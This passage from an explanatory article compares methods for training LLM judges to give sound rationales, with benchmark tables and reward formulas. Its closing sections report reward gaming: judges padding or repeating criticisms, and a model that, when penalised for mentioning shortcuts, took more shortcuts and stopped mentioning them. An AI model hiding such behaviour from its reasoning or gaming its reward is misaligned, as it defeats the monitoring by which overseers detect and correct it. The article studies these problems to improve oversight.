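For the RM-R1 model this is 0.35/0.65, or 54%, so luck could account for all its flawed critiques. Luck can't account for all the flawed rationales of RRM-32B, another reward model trained to reason, which Lai and colleagues tested on pairs from RewardBench 2. RRM-32B was right 88.5% of the time, so at most 13% of its right verdicts were lucky, but 36.7% of them had flawed rationales. In the remaining cases, something must have led it to the better answer more reliably than chance. It may have relied on a superficial feature that good answers in the benchmark tend to share, or on a sound reason that it didn't write down. The grader may also have been too strict in judging the rationales.

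### Same accuracy, different reasons

Lai and colleagues also used HelpSteer3 to compare models with and without long thinking, all of which gave a rationale. "Flawed" is again the share of right verdicts with a flawed rationale, but Gemini 3 Pro did the grading, so the figures don't match those above.

| | Right, without thinking | Flawed | Right, with thinking | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.5% | 20.5% | 76.0% | 11.7% |
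| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% | 44.8% | 72.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9% | 24.9% | 77.5% | 29.5% |

Thinking hardly changed how often the four judges were right, but three gave clearly better reasons with it and the fourth, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave worse ones. A benchmark that counts only right verdicts would not detect these changes in the reasons.

Whether a judge's reasons are sound may matter in training. RRM-32B and an ordinary Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, but RRM-32B's rationales were flawed much more often. On HelpSteer3, 59% of its right verdicts had flawed rationales, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each judge. Rewards rose in both runs, but the policy kept improving on outside tests with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. This is suggestive,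 though the comparison covers only two judges, which also differ in size and in how they were trained.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure reasons in finer detail. They had GPT-5 split the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points, usually three to seven per pair. Each judge then listed five reasons, and another model matched them with the human points one to one, so that a single vague remark couldn't count several times. The score, which they call rationale consistency, is

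rationale consistency = average of (points matched / points the human made)

In one example, a user wants short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The human annotator chose answer B and made four points, including that answer A leaves out the product's name and goes over 100 characters. Both models also chose B, but OpenAI's o3 matched three of the four points and the smaller o3-mini matched none. o3-mini praised B's emoji and noted that B is labelled as under 100 characters, but didn't count the characters.

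Across the benchmark, o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models reached a consistency of only about 0.4. It is hard to say how bad that is without knowing how well a second person would do. People evidently differ a good deal too. Wang and colleagues hired three annotators for each example in a separate set of 350 creative-writing examples, and only 207 examples were left after they dropped the ones on which the annotators disagreed.

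Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to describe right verdicts with wrong reasons. Elsewhere the term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims, and nothing in these results suggests that o3-mini was pretending.

### Paying for reasons as well as verdicts

The obvious remedy is to reward the rationale too. Wang and colleagues multiply two rewards:

reward = rationale reward × outcome reward

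The outcome reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so good reasons earn nothing if the verdict is wrong. The rationale reward is a measure from search engines called average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list:

rationale reward = (sum of the precision at each match) / (points the human made)

Precision at a match is the share of the judge's reasons, up to and including that one, that match a human reason. Suppose the human made four points and the judge lists five reasons. If the judge's first and second reasons match, the precision is 1 both times and the reward is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If only its fourth and fifth match, the reward is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.16. Training on verdicts alone would give a reward of 1 in both cases.

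Wang and colleagues trained each of two Qwen3 models twice, once with this reward and once with the outcome reward alone. With this reward, average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench was 82.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 84.6% for the 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 76.8% and 80.3% with the outcome reward alone. Most of the gain came on JudgeBench, where many pairs have a checkable answer, so the judges had learned more than how to sound like the annotators.

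Training on verdicts alone made the judges' reasons worse. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 fell from 0.25 to 0.21, while training with the combined reward raised it to 0.37. On creative writing, which the training didn't cover, the combined reward raised it only from 0.24 to 0.25. After training on verdicts alone, 62% of the judges' reasons praised one answer without mentioning the other, up from 18%.

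Human explanations are expensive, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, try to stretch a small number of them. They used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preferred answer. A helper model learns from the critiques which key points a good rationale should cover, and then writes such lists for the other pairs. A second helper marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's rationale. The quality score is

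q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of matched points, u the number missing and e the number incorrect. A judge that covers three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/(6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If it had omitted both of the others, it would score 0.75, so saying nothing costs less than a false statement. A right verdict then earns 1 + λq, where λ sets the weight of the rationale, and a wrong verdict earns 0.

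If every attempt at a pair ends in the wrong verdict, there is nothing to reward, so Li and colleagues show the judge the key points it missed or got wrong, without revealing the right answer, and let it revise one attempt. The helpers are needed only in training.

Compared with training on verdicts alone, the full method raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 65.9% to 69.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 67.4% to 70.3% for Gemma3-12B. Rewarding better rationales accounted for only part of the gain. When Li and colleagues removed the quality score from Gemma's reward but kept the revisions, average accuracy was still about 68.2%, so the score added about 2.2 points. The score also lowered the share of right verdicts with flawed critiques from 25.8% to 17.1%.

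### Checking a reason without a human one

A rationale can differ from the human one and still be good. The method in *Judging the Justification*, called DeCert, therefore uses no human explanations. It gives each rationale three scores between 0 and 1. Soundness is whether its claims are supported by the answers and follow from one another. Coverage is whether it addresses the issues that matter, which a language model lists without having read the rationale. Decision support is whether the claims are enough to justify the verdict. The overall quality is

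quality = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3)

A rationale with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a quality of 0.43, while an ordinary average would give 0.63, so high scores elsewhere can't make up for one serious weakness.

Decision support takes the worst case that the rationale leaves open. For questions about code, DeCert gives correctness a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a rationale shows that answer A is better on correctness and equal on clarity, but doesn't mention the other two criteria. If B were better on both of those, A's lead would be

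0.40 − 0.25 − 0.20 + 0 = −0.05

The rationale therefore doesn't quite justify choosing A. If it also shows that the answers are equally complete, A's lead is at least 0.15, which is enough to justify the verdict. DeCert adds 1 to the minimum lead and divides by 2, giving a score of 0.475 in the first case and 0.575 in the second.

To train a judge, the researchers collect eight judgments of each pair and teach the judge to prefer the best to the worst. A right verdict always ranks above a wrong one. If all eight verdicts are right, a judge trained on verdicts alone learns nothing from the pair, but one trained with DeCert can still learn from the contrast between the best and worst rationales. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training comparisons came from such pairs.

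The table shows how adding rationales to training affects verdicts. Each row compares training on verdicts alone with training on both. The benchmarks differ across rows, so only the gains within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Judge | Verdicts only | With rationales | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 76.8% | 82.9% | 6.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | 80.3% | 84.6% | 4.3 |
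| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | Qwen, 7 billion | 61.6% | 64.8% | 3.2 |
| *Judging the Justification* | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.2% | 54.8% | 3.6 |
| *Judging the Justification* | Qwen3-8B | 60.9% | 64.1% | 3.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 69.2% | 3.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma3-12B | 67.4% | 70.3% | 2.9 |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 76.4% | 78.0% | 1.6 |
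| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 75.3% | 75.5% | 0.2 |

Every method showed a gain, but each figure comes from the method's own developers. When Li and colleagues reran two of the rival methods on their own data, the gains largely disappeared. The method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* scored 0.3 points above training on verdicts alone with Qwen3-4B and 0.2 below it with Gemma3-12B. Wang and colleagues' method scored 0.1 and 0.8 points below it on the same two models, but was at a disadvantage because it could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, a fifth of what the other methods had.

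Results from Lai and colleagues also show that better reasons don't necessarily bring better verdicts. They reward their judge only if its verdict is right and its rationale passes a check. On HelpSteer3, this cut the share of the 14-billion-parameter judge's right verdicts that had flawed rationales from 46.9% to 29.2%, but accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 76.3%. Accuracy stayed at 65.7% on the human preferences in PPE, but rose from 88.1% to 92.0% on RewardBench 2.

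### Whose reasons are good?

Three of these methods treat a human explanation as the right one. But people who have to justify a choice often give reasons that are easy to state, which may not be their real ones. Suppose an annotator prefers a letter of condolence for its warmth but writes that it is "more detailed". These methods would then score a judge that cites the warmth below one that cites the detail.

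An annotator can also leave out good reasons. Suppose the annotator makes two main points and the judge makes three true ones, only one of which matches the annotator's. The judge's precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2, and its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.4. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* rewards a critique only if this score is above 0.5, so the judge would get no credit for its reasons. The gains in accuracy suggest that human explanations are still useful for training, but they don't show that the explanations give the annotators' actual reasons.

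Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write most of the reference reasons. For RewardBench 2 and PPE, it saw which answer was supposed to be better and then explained why. When Gemini 3 Pro judged the PPE pairs itself, it agreed with people on only 62.7% of them, so for more than a third of the pairs it probably wrote the reference reason for a verdict it would have rejected. Gemini 3 Pro also graded all the judges' rationales, including its own, against these references, and had the fewest flawed ones (5.6% on HelpSteer3). Lai and colleagues checked its grading against human annotators, but its first place still means little because it was graded by itself against its own references.

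The results depend heavily on the choice of grader and references. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of flawed rationales on HelpSteer3 was 26.1% in one paper and 12.4% in the other. Wang and colleagues found that two graders gave nearly identical scores, but their graders had the easier task of matching short points with a list.

Judging a rationale is much harder without a human one to compare it with. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or not, then tested how often models agreed with those labels.

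| Grader | Judging the critique directly | Comparing it with the main human points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 73% |

They chose GPT-5-mini with the human points for training, partly because it is cheap. Its verdicts differed from theirs on 7 of the 49 critiques, so about one reward in seven may be wrong. With so few critiques, the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

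This result is a reason for caution about DeCert, which relies on language models rather than human rationales to check a judge's reasons. But DeCert splits the task into small checks, which should be easier than giving a single overall grade. It also brought the judge's reasons closer to unseen human ones, raising an average-precision score from 0.21 to 0.26.

### Training what a judge says

Rewarding a judge for its explanations gives it something new to exploit. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, an early version of the reward counted how many of the human's points the critique covered. The judge learned to write more criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse. The researchers switched to the F1 score, which also penalises irrelevant points. Late in long training runs, the judge began to repeat the same criticism, until the researchers told the grader to check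 for repetition.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to write good reasons without using them, and its verdicts contradicted its own reasoning. The researchers therefore multiply the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict.

Google reported a more worrying case in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The model in this case was solving tasks rather than judging. A small training run, not part of any product, accidentally penalised it for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

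If the signs in the solutions are a good guide, shortcuts rose from 100 at the start to 126 at the end, and those the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

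The same thing could happen to a judge. If it loses reward for mentioning that it prefers long answers, it may stop preferring them or only stop mentioning length. With Wang and colleagues' combined reward, 0.05% of reasons praised only one answer, compared with 62% after training on verdicts alone. Reasons about style alone also became much rarer, but the text by itself can't show whether style still influenced the verdicts.

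The danger is smaller here than in Google's run for two reasons. First, these methods mostly reward a judge for finding real faults, which it can't do without examining the answers, whereas it can avoid a penalty on certain words just by not using them. Second, the verdicts changed as well as the text. DeCert's extra comparisons between right verdicts raised the share of RM-Bench pairs that the judge got right in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%, although they also gave it more training data.

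DeCert's developers also edited one answer in each of about 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, for example by removing an error. The trained Llama judge updated what it wrote about the issue in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5% before training. Its rationales had become more responsive to the answers, but the developers say this doesn't establish that the rationales reflect how the judge decides. A developer could investigate that by testing the judge with a planted cue, such as an expert label, before and after training, and checking whether the cue's effect on verdicts shrinks as much as its mentions in the rationales do.

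Google's comparison run suggests that a developer could reward a judge for its verdict and for a justification written for readers, but hide its private thinking from the grader. Training would then put less pressure on the thinking to look good, and the developer could still check it for reasons the justification leaves out.
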